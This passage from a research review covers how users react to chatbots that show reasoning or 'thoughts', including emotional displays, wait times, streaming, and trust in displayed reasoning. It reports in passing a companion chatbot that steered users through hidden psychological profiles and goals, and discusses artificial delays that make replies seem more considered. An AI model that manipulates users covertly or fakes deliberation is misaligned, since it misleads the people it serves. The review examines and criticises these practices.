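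The researchers found no sign that gender, app use or emotional intensity changed the effect of seeing the thoughts. But only 63 participants were frequent app users, and a study of this size could easily miss a moderate difference between subgroups. The group with visible thoughts happened to use mental health apps slightly more, but the effect remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

Seeing ELLMO's thoughts did not significantly change how much people wrote. People sent a median of 11 messages with the thoughts visible and 10 without, and a typical message had 14 words in both groups. One of Cox and colleagues' participants said that supportive thinking made them more open. ELLMO's thoughts could have had the same effect without lengthening messages, because people can reveal more without writing more.

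### What the comparison isolates

This design makes it hard to attribute the higher ratings to better replies. Both groups' chatbots followed the same prompt, and their replies had almost the same median length (29.0 and 28.5 words). If writing the thoughts first made the replies kinder, it did so in both groups.

Showing the thoughts still changed several things at once. People who saw them read about five extra words per turn, most of them sympathetic, or roughly 50 over ten messages. They also saw moving text and waited a second longer for each reply. As in the study by Cox and colleagues, no group saw a neutral message in the field where the thoughts appeared, and no group saw the same sympathetic words in the reply itself.

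A small robot study suggests that expressions of feeling may raise ratings of emotional responsiveness whether or not they appear in a separate field. In *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025), one group talked with a version of the humanoid robot NAO that expressed its own feelings and opinions aloud, such as "I've felt frustrated", as part of the conversation. This group rated the robot significantly higher on the emotional responsiveness part of PETS than the comparison group did. But several participants also mentioned the robot's gaze and the lights in its eyes, which a chatbot does not have.

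The ELLMO experiment also suggests that showing a chatbot's thoughts can help even when its replies are already sympathetic, unlike the brusque replies in Cox and colleagues' study. Visible thoughts raised ELLMO's rating for emotional responsiveness, although people who saw no thoughts already rated it far higher than Cox and colleagues' control group rated their chatbot.

#### Whose feelings were they?

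The team used an AI tool to sort all 2,195 thoughts and found that most expressed understanding or validation, such as "Longing for connection is painful", so "That makes me sad" is a slightly misleading example of what participants read. Many other thoughts contained emotional words, but it was often unclear whose emotion they described. "That makes me feel frustrated" attributes a feeling to the chatbot, while "Feeling overwhelmed and in need of support" makes sense only as a description of the user. About one thought in nine addressed the user directly, despite instructions not to, as in "Feeling your frustration and helplessness".

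The experiment therefore tested a mixture of apparent feelings and signs of understanding. The signs of understanding were more common and may explain more of the increase in ratings, but the published analysis does not compare different kinds of thought.

The researchers also did not ask whether the thoughts seemed authentic. They acknowledge that they do not know this, whether people kept reading the field throughout the conversation, or whether people took the text to represent something happening inside the system. They suspect, though participants did not report this, that lines such as "Feeling hesitation and anxiety" seem inauthentic because they repeat the user's emotion without reacting to it. That is plausible, since a friend who hears about a frightening diagnosis would normally express concern, not say that they are frightened of it too.

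### The researchers' ethical recommendations

Schmidmaier and colleagues worry that such a display could lead people to overestimate a chatbot's emotional intelligence, and that vulnerable users could become attached to it. They recommend that designers:

- present the thoughts as a design feature and not as evidence of consciousness;
- avoid wording that claims actual emotional states;
- remind users from time to time, in long conversations, that the system is artificial;
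- make sure that users can reach human support.

For therapy, they suggest keeping mainly to acknowledgement and validation, because a chatbot may misread a person's feelings and then display the mistake.

The advice on wording would rule out "That makes me sad", the example thought in the team's own prompt. It would probably allow "Longing for connection is painful", which makes no claim about the chatbot. Most of the thoughts were of this second kind, so a display that followed the recommendations might keep much of the benefit. But the experiment did not test such a display, and the reminders might also change how people read it.

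People discussing painful topics gave higher empathy ratings in both groups, which may mean they are more sensitive to empathic signals. The team warns that although a supportive chatbot could help these people more, a manipulative one could also exploit them more easily.

### Beliefs and knowledge

A chatbot can also display beliefs about the user. Göldi and Rietsche (2024), in *Chatbot Agents Displaying Non-factive Reasoning Enhance Expectation Confirmation*, examined the wording of such statements in three studies with a total of 280 participants. Their chatbot displayed its intermediate reasoning as extra messages in the conversation, marked with a brain icon. Schmidmaier and colleagues quote two of the phrasings, "I anticipate that the user will..." and "I'm attempting to understand how the user is".

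Both phrasings are non-factive, a term from linguistics. A factive verb takes for granted that what follows is true. "Know" is factive, as PsyPost's *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth* explains, because nobody can know something false; they can only believe it. Suppose a chatbot is working on a message from a woman who has quarrelled with her sister:

- Factive: "I know that the user is angry with her sister."
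- Non-factive: "I believe that the user is angry with her sister."

If the woman is hurt, not angry, the factive sentence is false. The non-factive sentence presents her anger as the chatbot's view, which may be wrong, so she can correct it without disputing a claim to know what she feels.

Göldi and Rietsche found that displaying reasoning as belief significantly improved expectation confirmation, which is how well a system meets people's expectations. The standard advice for designers is to set low expectations so that users are not disappointed and keep using the chatbot, but low expectations also give people little reason to try it. Göldi and Rietsche suggest that non-factive displays, such as belief, could help a product stand out while still satisfying its users.

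Tentative wording might help for several reasons. A chatbot judges someone's feelings from only a few lines of text, so it will often be wrong, and people may forgive a wrong guess more readily than a wrong claim to knowledge. Tentative wording also leaves the user as the authority on their own feelings. And "I'm attempting to understand" sets low expectations, which an ordinary reply can meet. This last explanation fits expectation confirmation most closely, but the finding does not establish which one is right.

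Expectation confirmation is also different from warmth, since a blunt chatbot can match expectations if people expect bluntness. And a chatbot does not seem to need tentative wording to appear empathic. "Feeling their uncertainty and worry" assumes the person is uncertain and worried, yet ratings of ELLMO rose when it displayed thoughts like this. A direct test would give people the same thoughts in both wordings and measure warmth, which neither study did. It would also need to check how the wording affects trust in the answer, which is separate from whether the chatbot seems kind.

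*Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), a design proposal about conversational user interfaces, suggests that a chatbot's displayed reasoning could refer openly to the user's state of mind, such as a fear of being judged, and to how the chatbot plans to respond. One mock-up imitates ChatGPT's reasoning panel and another uses a thought bubble. The proposal also suggests that referring to earlier conversations could make people feel known, but notes that perfect recall has raised privacy concerns. The paper reports no tests with users.

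### When people saw what a companion believed about them

An interview study by Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, offers some evidence on how people react to a chatbot's beliefs about them. In the study, 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a companion chatbot the team had built. In the background, Day's system kept a psychological profile of each person, goals for future conversations and advice on how to talk to them. One profile described "deep-seated guilt", and one goal was to explore the person's difficulty in setting boundaries. These notes guided what Day wrote, so they influenced the conversation much more than a decorative line in a panel would.

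Participants did not see the notes until interviews at the end of the month. All 22 then saw their conversations differently, but they disagreed about whether they would have wanted to know. P16 concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation". She thought that seeing its plan during the chats would have helped her organise her replies, because she had felt "dragged" along by its questions. P12 was glad that Day had goals, since they stopped it from being "a wet blanket", but he preferred not to see them because he feared he would be "constantly thinking about it" and looking for hooks. A third participant compared Day to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without thinking about how it works.

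After seeing the notes, twelve participants wanted more control, such as being able to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". Sixteen still credited Day with adapting to them. Yun and colleagues conclude that designers should let users see a chatbot's workings on request, an approach they call "translucent design". That would suit both P16 and P12.

These reactions may not carry over to reasoning that people see from the start. The participants learned all at once, after a month of personal conversations, that Day had been following a plan, and the surprise may have caused some of their disenchantment. The group was also small and well educated, and they were talking to the people who had made the chatbot.

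Day sometimes expressed feelings in its replies, and one participant said in an interview that this "made me feel weird" and "kind of made me feel bad for it". That participant behaved differently towards Day afterwards, and another felt guilty and stopped teasing it. An empathy questionnaire would miss this discomfort, because someone could give a chatbot a high score for emotional responsiveness and still find its feelings a burden. The risk is probably greater when a chatbot seems hurt by the user than when, like ELLMO, it seems sad about the user's troubles.

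### Reading DeepSeek's reasoning about personal problems

DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, became popular in January 2025. Its R1 model displayed its reasoning before each reply, and many young people in China used it for emotional support. The BBC's *'DeepSeek moved me to tears'* describes a woman in Hubei province who asked DeepSeek whether she was sharing too much with family and friends. "When I read its thought process, I felt so moved that I cried," she wrote on the social network RedNote.

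The reasoning she read suggested that her view of herself as an over-sharer might come from a deep desire for approval. It also included a note on how to answer: "Response should offer practical advice while being empathetic." The reply affirmed her self-awareness and gave her steps for deciding whether anything needed to change. She told the BBC that DeepSeek "really tries to understand your question and get to know you as a person".

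The woman in Hubei apparently took the note as a sign of care, though a reader could easily have taken it as proof that the empathy was calculated. Day's hidden notes included similar advice, such as to respond "with gentle validation", and several of its users felt manipulated when they learned of its plans. The woman may have reacted differently because DeepSeek displayed its plan before it replied, so she had nothing to discover later. The tentative interpretation of her behaviour may also have helped, in line with Göldi and Rietsche's finding, but one person's account cannot confirm either explanation.

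Another user told the BBC that DeepSeek's thought process was "beautiful". According to Shine's *AI as an emotional band-aid*, users praised DeepSeek's visible-thinking mode as compassionate and non-judgemental, and one said that DeepSeek was not always accurate but "tries hard". The BBC's main interviewee, Holly Wang, also teared up, but over a poetic line in a reply rather than the reasoning.

These accounts show that reading a chatbot's reasoning can move someone deeply, but not how often this happens. People who cried are more likely to post about it, and to interest a journalist, than people who found the text dull or never read it.

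As of December 2026, no interview study or systematic analysis of posts seems to have examined how people respond to a visible reasoning trace about their own problems. Wu, Hu and Yan (2026) interviewed 17 Chinese women who had used AI chatbots for more than six months for *When in need of emotional support, human or AI?* The women valued constant availability, privacy and freedom from judgement, and some complained that the chatbots forgot things or agreed with them too readily. The paper does not list visible reasoning among their reasons for choosing a chatbot over a friend. This is only weak evidence that it was unimportant to them, because the study was about choosing between people and AI, and the products it names are Doubao, Xingye and ChatGPT, not DeepSeek.

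## Does waiting make a chatbot seem to try harder?

Thinking displays take time, and people may treat that time as a sign of effort. Experiments suggest that a pause of several seconds can make a chatbot's answers seem more thoughtful. People also judge an answer more favourably when it appears gradually than when it appears all at once. There is much less evidence that waiting makes a chatbot seem warmer, and long waits put people off.

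### How people explained a five-second pause

In the experiment on emotional and expertise thinking, everyone who saw a thinking panel waited five seconds for the advice. Cox and colleagues found that people often described this wait as effort, but the kind of effort they described depended on what the panel showed.

People who saw emotionally supportive thinking tended to describe the pause as care. One felt that the chatbot "was deliberating my circumstances and took time to answer me mindfully", and another trusted that it "was taking its time to answer me seriously". People who saw expertise-focused thinking tended to give more mechanical descriptions. One wrote that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence", and another felt that it "was working for me to solve my problem".

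One person in the control group, which saw no thinking, complained that the AI had "put minimal effort into its response", then conceded that there was perhaps little more advice to give.

The pause was the same length however hard someone's problem was. People seem to have used the words in the panel to interpret the pause, which they might otherwise have blamed on a slow connection. The text and the pause always came together, so the pause itself may not have raised anyone's ratings. At least one person in the emotional group felt "irritated because it took too long".

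### The effort heuristic

The effort heuristic is the habit of judging quality by how much work seems to have gone into something. In the best-known study of it, Justin Kruger and colleagues (2004) asked people to rate a poem. According to Big Think, they told half the readers that the poem had taken four hours to write and the other half that it had taken much longer. Readers rated the poem more highly if they believed it had taken longer.

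People probably rely on this habit most when quality is hard to judge. Few readers can say exactly how good a poem is, but anyone can compare how long two poems took to write. Advice about a family quarrel is also hard to judge, because the person receiving it may not know whether it is good until they try it.

Effort does not always make something seem better. In two experiments reported in *Of great art and untalented artists*, Cho and Schwarz (2008) led people to think either that good art takes effort or that it takes talent. People inferred high quality from high effort only when they had the first idea in mind. Similarly, someone who thinks a good chatbot should know the answer immediately may take a pause as a sign of weakness.

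### The labor illusion

Kruger's readers were only told about the poet's effort. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) found that people can value a service more when they watch a website apparently working for them, even if the results are identical.

In the first experiment, 266 people used an imitation travel website to search for the same trip. Some got the results instantly, and others waited between 10 and 60 seconds. Some of those who waited saw only a progress bar. The rest also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and an animation of the fares as the website "found" them. Everyone got the same list of flights.

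People who watched the search valued the service at 5.36 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the progress bar. This score combined ratings of quality, willingness to use and pay for the service, and whether other people would approve of it. Scores tended to fall as the wait grew longer, with or without the display.

Buell and Norton then had 118 people try two competing websites, one instant and one slow, and choose between them. When the slow website displayed its work, 62% of people preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it displayed only a progress bar, 42% and 23% preferred it.

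The claim that people may prefer to wait comes from this result. But only about 59 people compared an instant website with one that displayed its work. If the groups were equal in size, a majority this small would have a p-value of about 0.07 against an even split. There is stronger evidence that people prefer waiting with visible work to waiting with a progress bar (p < 0.01).

#### Why visible work helped

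A third experiment, with 143 people, tested whether the display simply informed people about how much work the service did. Some participants saw a list of about 100 sites that the service was going to search, then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. They estimated that it had searched 53 sites on average, while those who watched the search estimated 28. Yet those who watched rated the service's value higher, at 5.13 compared with 4.49. Watching the work seems to have mattered more than believing there was a lot of it.

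People who watched the search also felt more grateful to the company. Buell and Norton argue that when people see a service working, they feel it has made an effort for them and value it more in return. Their statistical analysis fits this explanation but does not prove it, because the same people rated effort, gratitude and value in the same questionnaire. The person who felt that the chatbot "was working for me" may have had a similar reaction.

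In a fourth experiment, the amount of work the website actually did, searching 3 sites or 36, made no significant difference to people's ratings.

The effect of waiting depended on the quality of the result. In the final experiment, 280 people used an imitation dating website that displayed a profile of their "perfect match". When the match had an unattractive photograph, people who watched the website search for 15 seconds valued the website at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for people who got the match instantly. With an attractive photograph, the scores were 4.06 with the wait and 3.34 without it, although this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09). Some of Cox and colleagues' participants were similarly disappointed when promising thinking led to basic advice.

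These results may not fully apply to thinking displays, because a list of airline sites is more concrete than a chatbot's statement that it aims to be supportive. But the experiments separate visible work from waiting, which a thinking panel combines, and people using the travel website rewarded only the visible work.

### Waiting with nothing to read

People also wait for chatbot replies without seeing any displayed thinking. Tan, Messerschmidt, Yin and Nov tested the effect of such waits in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, presented in April 2026. They varied latency, the time between sending a message and seeing the first word of the reply.

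The 240 participants lived in the United States and already used AI assistants at least once a month. Each waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds for every reply, with only a pulsing cursor on the screen. The reply then appeared gradually, at the same speed for everyone. GPT-4o wrote all the replies.

Participants completed three tasks with the chatbot's help. Some created new material, such as a slogan for an educational website. Others worked on advice, such as an email to a friend thinking of leaving a marketing job to become an artist. All participants then rated the chatbot's responses from 1 to 7.

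Thoughtfulness ratings averaged 5.76 after a 2-second wait, 6.09 after 9 seconds and 6.11 after 20 seconds. The 2-second average was significantly lower than the other two, but waiting 20 seconds instead of 9 made almost no difference. Usefulness ratings were highest after 9 seconds, averaging 6.44 compared with 6.19 after 2 seconds. The paper's abstract also describes responses as less useful after 2 seconds than after 20, but that difference was not significant. The length of the wait did not significantly affect ratings of trust, clarity, relevance or understanding.

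The effect on thoughtfulness was small, about 0.3 standard deviations. Tan and colleagues tested seven ratings. After a strict correction for multiple tests, the thoughtfulness result is right at the threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.007), and the usefulness result does not reach it (p = 0.028).

The groups may also not be fully comparable, because the researchers excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% longer than intended. This rule allowed an overrun of 4 seconds in the 20-second group but only 0.4 seconds in the 2-second group, where a slightly slow connection could have been enough to exclude someone. It may therefore have removed different kinds of people from different groups.

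Participants rated whether the responses "were thoughtful and took the nuances of the task into account", so "thoughtful" here mostly meant well considered rather than considerate. None of the seven ratings was about warmth or empathy, and even the advice tasks concerned other people's problems. The experiment therefore suggests that a silent wait can make an answer seem more carefully prepared, but it didn't test whether waiting makes a chatbot seem kinder. The five-second pause in Cox and colleagues' experiment falls between the 2-second and 9-second waits, so it might have contributed to their ratings.

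#### What people thought was happening

Many people did not notice a delay. About 27% reported one after 2-second waits, 66% after 9 seconds and 82% after 20 seconds. The 140 people who did notice then described how it had affected them. Some of their answers fitted more than one of these categories:

| Response to the delay | Share of the 140 |
|---|---|
| It made little or no difference | 45% |
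| The AI was thinking or processing | 31% |
| The wait was acceptable if the answer was good | 14% |
| Something might be wrong with the system | 14% |
| They changed how they used the chatbot | 9% |
| It was frustrating, worrying or disruptive | 7% |
| They used the time productively | 4% |

Only 43 people, or 18% of all participants, interpreted the delay as deliberation. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but the comments do not suggest that most people consciously took a longer wait as a sign of more effort. Some drew the opposite conclusion. One person in the 20-second group wrote that the response time "made me question if my internet cut off".

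Longer waits did not significantly change how many messages people sent. That may be because they were being paid to finish the tasks, whereas someone using a chatbot by choice can leave.

### The same answer, streamed or shown at once

Most chatbots stream their replies, so the text appears gradually. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, examined what happens when it appears almost instantly. Their data came from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors type a message and two anonymous AI models answer side by side. Visitors can then declare a tie or vote for the better answer, which is called a decisive vote.

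In March 2026 the website began to reuse stored answers to save money. When a model had already answered the same opening message, the software chose at random whether to show the visitor a fresh answer or one of that model's stored answers. The developers had meant stored answers to appear gradually, like fresh ones, but a software fault cut the pauses short. A typical stored answer appeared in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for a fresh one.

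The random draw matters because fast and slow answers normally differ in other ways. Easy questions get short answers, which finish sooner, and some of the best models are slow. In this study, how a visitor received an answer from a given model to a given message was random, so the two groups should have had similar visitors and answers of similar quality. Chen and colleagues' checks supported this. For example, stored answers were only about 1% longer than fresh ones within each combination of model and message.

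Stored answers did much worse. In 1,005 decisive votes, appearing instantly lowered an answer's chance of winning by 25.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 17 to 34). Stored answers won only 22% of direct matchups with fresh ones.

A fresh answer's wording usually differs from the stored answer it replaces, so Chen and colleagues also looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. The percentages do not add up to 100 because each text was competing with other answers, not with itself.

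This second comparison is not randomised, because each text had to be streamed to one visitor before the website could store it and show it to others, usually within a few hours. But it rules out differences in wording, and the random draw in the first comparison guards against differences between visitors. Both comparisons suggest an effect of about the same size.

#### How voters justified their choices

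Visitors could attach labels to their votes. When the same text appeared at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. They criticised the content, although only the delivery had changed. The labels were optional, so people may have used them to justify a vague dislike.

Stored answers received fewer thumbs-up partly because of the contrast with an answer still unfolding beside them. But they also received fewer when both answers on the screen appeared at once.

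The messages were often simple. The random draw applied only when several people had sent the same message, such as a question about the capital of France, and the ten most common messages accounted for 62% of the answers involved. People rarely word personal messages identically, so the draw probably included few about problems such as a quarrel with a sister. Voters also chose the better answer without rating warmth, so a similar effect on perceived care is possible but untested.

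### Slower answers and fewer follow-up questions

If people credited a chatbot for taking longer, slower answers should also have won more votes. Chen and colleagues tested this in 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were fresh. They measured whether each answer took longer than usual for its model and length. To separate the effect of the wait from that of the content, they focused on delays on days when the model was also slow for other visitors.

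Slower answers were not detectably more likely to win. For a doubling of the time, the 95% confidence interval for the change in an answer's chance of winning runs from a loss of 5.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.4. This matches the travel website experiment, in which visible work raised people's ratings but a longer wait did not.

Slow answers made people less likely to continue. The chance of a second question averaged 23%, and each doubling of the wait lowered it by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, the typical wait was nearly two minutes.

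Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT. Across 4.4 million replies, people were less likely to send another message when the reply was slower. But when the researchers used only delays caused by busy periods, they found no clear effect for GPT-4 and similar models, or for users in the United States.

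The drop in follow-up questions shows that long waits change behaviour, but not that they make a chatbot seem less caring. People may stop asking questions because they are impatient or because they have what they needed.

### Three different kinds of timing

Tan and colleagues found a benefit from waiting and Chen and colleagues did not, but they studied different parts of the wait.

| What varied | Evidence | Result |
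|---|---|---|
| Time before the first word | Tan and colleagues' experiment | Answers seemed more thoughtful after 9 or 20 seconds than after 2 |
| Whether the text unfolded or appeared at once | compar:IA random draw | Answers that appeared at once were 25.8 points less likely to win |
| Total time until an unfolding answer was complete | compar:IA slow periods | No detectable benefit in votes, and fewer follow-up questions |

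In Tan and colleagues' experiment, every reply appeared at the same speed, and only the wait before it started varied. In the random draw on compar:IA, stored answers appeared almost all at once. During slow periods on compar:IA, the text still appeared gradually but took longer to finish.

The total time on compar:IA included the wait before the first word, so the two studies overlap a little. But the website showed neither answer until both models had started. If one model was slow to begin, the visitor waited for both and had no reason to credit only the slow one with thinking. The votes could therefore have missed the effect that Tan and colleagues found.

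A thinking panel usually changes more than one thing at once, because it delays the answer and, in some products, also reveals the thinking text gradually. No experiment seems to have measured warmth while varying the delay and the thinking text separately.

### Effort or easier reading?

The compar:IA result fits the labor illusion, with the unfolding text as the visible work, but it could also arise because unfolding text is easier to read. A block of text that appears all at once can be daunting, and people may skim it, while a comfortable pace helps them follow it.

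Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhou and colleagues (2025) that fits this explanation. People read the same texts at different speeds, and they rated both quality and comfort highest at a pace slightly faster than average reading. The effect was small, though, and comfort could explain much of it without any belief about how hard the AI had worked.

If reading is the explanation, the penalty for showing an answer all at once should be larger for long answers, because people can take in a short one at a glance. A test across all lengths found no clear trend. The estimated penalty was 19 points for answers under 300 characters and 48 points for those over 1,500, but the estimate for short answers is very uncertain.

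A third possibility is that people take an answer that appears in a fraction of a second for a stock reply that the chatbot gives everyone. They would then be judging whether the answer was written for them, which is not quite the same as judging effort. This could matter more for personal problems, since few people want a standard reply to bad news.

Chen and colleagues propose an experiment in which everyone sees the same answer at the same pace, but half are told that software sets the pace regardless of how much work the model has done. If people like unfolding text because they infer effort from it, those who are told this should like it less. If people like it only because it is easier to read, being told this should make no difference.

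### When a delay backfires

Before large language models became common, many chatbots could reply almost instantly, and some designers slowed them down to make them seem more human. The airline Lufthansa did this with its chatbot Mildred after customers complained that it answered unnaturally fast. Research on such delays produced conflicting results. In one experiment, delays made a chatbot seem more human and left people more satisfied, while in another they made a chatbot less likeable.

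Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues (2022), in *Opposing Effects of Response Time in Human–Chatbot Interaction*, thought that people's previous experience might explain the conflict. They had 202 people from a university's student pool ask a chatbot for help choosing a mobile phone plan. The chatbot replied either instantly or after an average of 2.3 seconds. Participants then rated social presence, the sense of personal, sociable and sensitive human contact. Social presence is closer to warmth than anything Tan or Chen and their colleagues measured.

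| Social presence (1–7) | Instant reply | Delayed reply |
|---|---|---|
| People who had never used a chatbot | 3.12 | 3.80 |
| People who had used one before | 4.25 | 3.74 |

The delay raised social presence for novices but lowered it for experienced users. Gnewuch and colleagues explain this as an expectancy violation, a reaction to unexpected behaviour. Novices had only chatted with people, who need time to type, so an instant reply seemed strange to them, while experienced users were used to instant replies and found a pause strange.

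The researchers randomised the delay but could not randomise experience, so some other difference between novices and experienced users might explain the results. The results also come from a time when experienced users expected instant answers. Today's experienced users are familiar with chatbots that pause to "think" and may find a short delay normal. If expectations explain the results, the effect of a given delay will keep changing as products change.

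Expectations also depend on the task. Chen and colleagues cite research by Efendić and colleagues (2020), who found that people considered predictions from a slow algorithm less accurate. People seemed to expect prediction to be easy for an algorithm, so they gave it no credit for extra effort. But Tan and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people judged a slow algorithm more accurate. A pause may help when the problem seems difficult and hurt when it seems easy. For example, a ten-second wait might seem respectful before a reply about a bereavement but absurd before the name of a capital city, although neither study tested this.

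#### Silence in spoken conversation

Pauses are harder to tolerate in speech. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, Maslych, Katebi and colleagues (2025) had people talk aloud with virtual reality characters that took 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds to respond. Delays above 4 seconds made the experience worse, whereas people in Tan and colleagues' study responded well to 9-second waits in a text chat.

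In some conversations, the character filled the pause with a thinking gesture and a phrase such as "Hmm, let's see...". This made its response seem quicker, especially when the delay was long. A loading icon with a processing sound had no significant effect, although it also indicated that a reply was coming. Maslych and colleagues did not test text displays, but their results suggest that how a system fills a wait matters.

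### Adding a delay on purpose

Tan and colleagues suggest that developers of writing and research tools might deliberately slow some replies, since very fast ones can seem shallow. Chen and colleagues advise against adding delays to make answers seem more thoughtful, because slower answers received no more votes and led to fewer follow-up questions. They do recommend testing whether stored answers would do better if they appeared at a readable pace.

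A chatbot that has its answer ready but waits several seconds to show it can also mislead users into thinking it considered their problem more carefully than it did. Tan and colleagues acknowledge this danger and note that inexperienced users may be the most likely to trust a slow answer too much. They recommend that designers who use timing to influence people explain this or let users control the speed. But explaining the pause might remove its benefit if people value it only because they think the chatbot is working.

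## Does seeing the reasoning make people trust the answer too much?

Displayed reasoning tends to make people more willing to accept an AI's answer, though the effect is usually small. Sometimes people over-rely on the AI and accept answers they should reject. But reasoning can also help them notice mistakes, especially when they have something to check it against.

This evidence comes from tasks with right and wrong answers, such as logic problems, fact-checking and simulated hiring. None of the studies measured warmth. They are more relevant to competence, because trusting an answer usually means believing the system can get it right. In Cox and colleagues' experiment on personal advice, the closest measure to trust was the "understanding and trust" part of PETS, which is mostly about understanding.

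### When people know something the AI does not

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) asked 752 people to act as hiring managers and decide whether to hire candidates, each scored from 1 to 5 for education and for experience. Participants studied ten past decisions to learn what the company was looking for. The AI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ten decisions.

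Each person judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants and the AI had the same information. For the other 20, participants also saw a score for personality fit, which stood for an impression from meeting the candidate. This score counted for more than either of the other two scores. The researchers told participants that the AI did not have it. They designed the task so that the AI was more accurate than people without the personality score but less accurate than people with it.

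Participants first made each decision alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and could change their minds. They earned 7.5 cents for every correct decision but did not find out which ones were correct.

Before the recommendation, one of the three groups saw a spinning icon with the words "AI is thinking". Another saw brief reasoning, about 60 words in the published example, and the third saw an extensive version of about 180 words with three reasons. The candidate in the example had little education and moderate experience. The brief reasoning was that the company had already rejected someone with the same experience and much better education.

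The icon stayed on screen for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear, so a longer wait cannot explain any difference between those two groups. Cox and colleagues did not match waiting times in their comparison with no thinking.

| | "AI is thinking" | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, person knows more | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
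| Accuracy gained from the extra fact | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When people knew the personality score, those who saw only the icon went against the AI in about 23 out of 100 decisions. Those who saw brief reasoning did so in about 19, and those who saw extensive reasoning in about 18. Seeing the reasoning therefore led people to side with the AI in four or five more decisions out of 100, even though they knew the AI lacked the most important fact.

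The extra fact also helped people less if they had seen reasoning. People who saw the icon made 18 more correct decisions per 100 than in the first stage, compared with 16 more for those who saw brief reasoning and 15 more for those who saw extensive reasoning. Each person made only 20 decisions at this stage, so the largest gap, 3.2 points, was about two-thirds of one decision, or five cents in bonuses.

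Even this may overstate the harm, because the gain is the difference between the two stages and can shrink if people started higher or finished lower. Chen, Gao and Liang report that seeing the reasoning made people slightly more accurate in the first stage, when following the AI was usually wise. If it added one correct decision per 100 in that stage, the extensive group would have finished about two correct decisions per 100 behind the icon group, not three. "Crowds out" is also a strong term, since all three groups made good use of the personality score.

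The reasoning was more one-sided than a real trace because the researchers had Gemini's reasoning rewritten. The prompt for the extensive version required three reasons supporting the final decision, and the prompt for the brief version ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". Real traces often include second thoughts, so they might persuade people less.

#### Did length matter?

In the hiring experiment, brief and extensive reasoning produced almost the same agreement, although the extensive version was about three times as long. One good reason may be enough to make a recommendation seem sound. By contrast, *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations increased 301 participants' confidence in the AI's answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. These results may be compatible, because the hiring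 experiment measured decisions rather than confidence, and people can feel surer of a decision they would have made anyway.

#### A similar problem with personal advice

As in the hiring task, someone who asks a chatbot for personal advice knows things that the chatbot does not. A person who has quarrelled with their sister, for example, may know how she reacted to earlier apologies. Plausible reasoning from the chatbot about the sister's feelings might lead them to give this knowledge too little weight. No experiment seems to have tested this, and people may defend their view of their own sister more firmly than their view of an imaginary job candidate.

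### Confident and hesitant wording

The tone of the reasoning can affect trust as much as its quality. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check facts with a chatbot. Each person entered six questions the researchers had supplied, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. For each one, participants read the chatbot's answer and reasoning, then decided whether to accept the answer.

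For three of the questions, the reasoning contained a deliberate error. The researchers also added a confident final sentence to the reasoning for two questions ("I am confident in my reasoning") and a hesitant one for two others ("I am not fully sure about my thinking process").

People accepted 96% of answers after a confident sentence, 91% when there was no such sentence and 84% after a hesitant one. Their trust in the information was 4.14, 3.97 and 3.75 out of 5, respectively. Compared with no sentence, a hesitant one significantly lowered trust in the information, and a confident one significantly raised trust in the chatbot as a whole.

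People accepted 94% of answers with correct reasoning and 86% of answers with faulty reasoning, a gap of 8 percentage points. The gap between confident and hesitant wording was larger, at 12 points. This wording gave no clue to whether the reasoning was sound, because the researchers had attached confident and hesitant sentences equally often to correct and faulty reasoning.

Whether the lower acceptance of faulty reasoning reflects good judgement depends on the answer. In the published example about Miami, the faulty reasoning placed the city in California, but its conclusion that Miami is not on the West Coast was correct. Anyone who rejected this answer because of the error would have rejected a true statement. The result shows that people noticed flaws in the reasoning, but it does not show that they made better decisions.

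Sun and colleagues also showed some people the reasoning with the answer, some after a short delay and some only if they clicked a button. The timing made no significant difference, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Because everyone had access to the reasoning, the study cannot show whether displaying it raises trust.

#### When hesitation is useful

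Hesitant wording is most useful when it appears with wrong answers. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), researchers added hesitant wording only to the AI messages they knew were wrong. People's acceptance of those messages fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct messages hardly changed, going from 79% to 74%.

The hesitant wording had no significant effect when the system's own measure of uncertainty determined where it appeared. That measure flagged 42 messages, of which 29 were wrong and 13 were correct. This setup is closer to ordinary use, because a chatbot has no list of its own mistakes.

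*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites earlier research in which a confident tone, with words such as "definitely" and "obvious", increased people's trust even in wrong answers.

The effect of tentative wording may depend on what people are judging. Göldi and Rietsche found that a chatbot met people's expectations better when it presented its reasoning as belief. In fact-checking, however, hesitation reduced trust. A person might appreciate "I think she may feel hurt" in a conversation about their sister but distrust the same hedging about a simple fact, such as which state Miami is in.

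### Full traces and summaries

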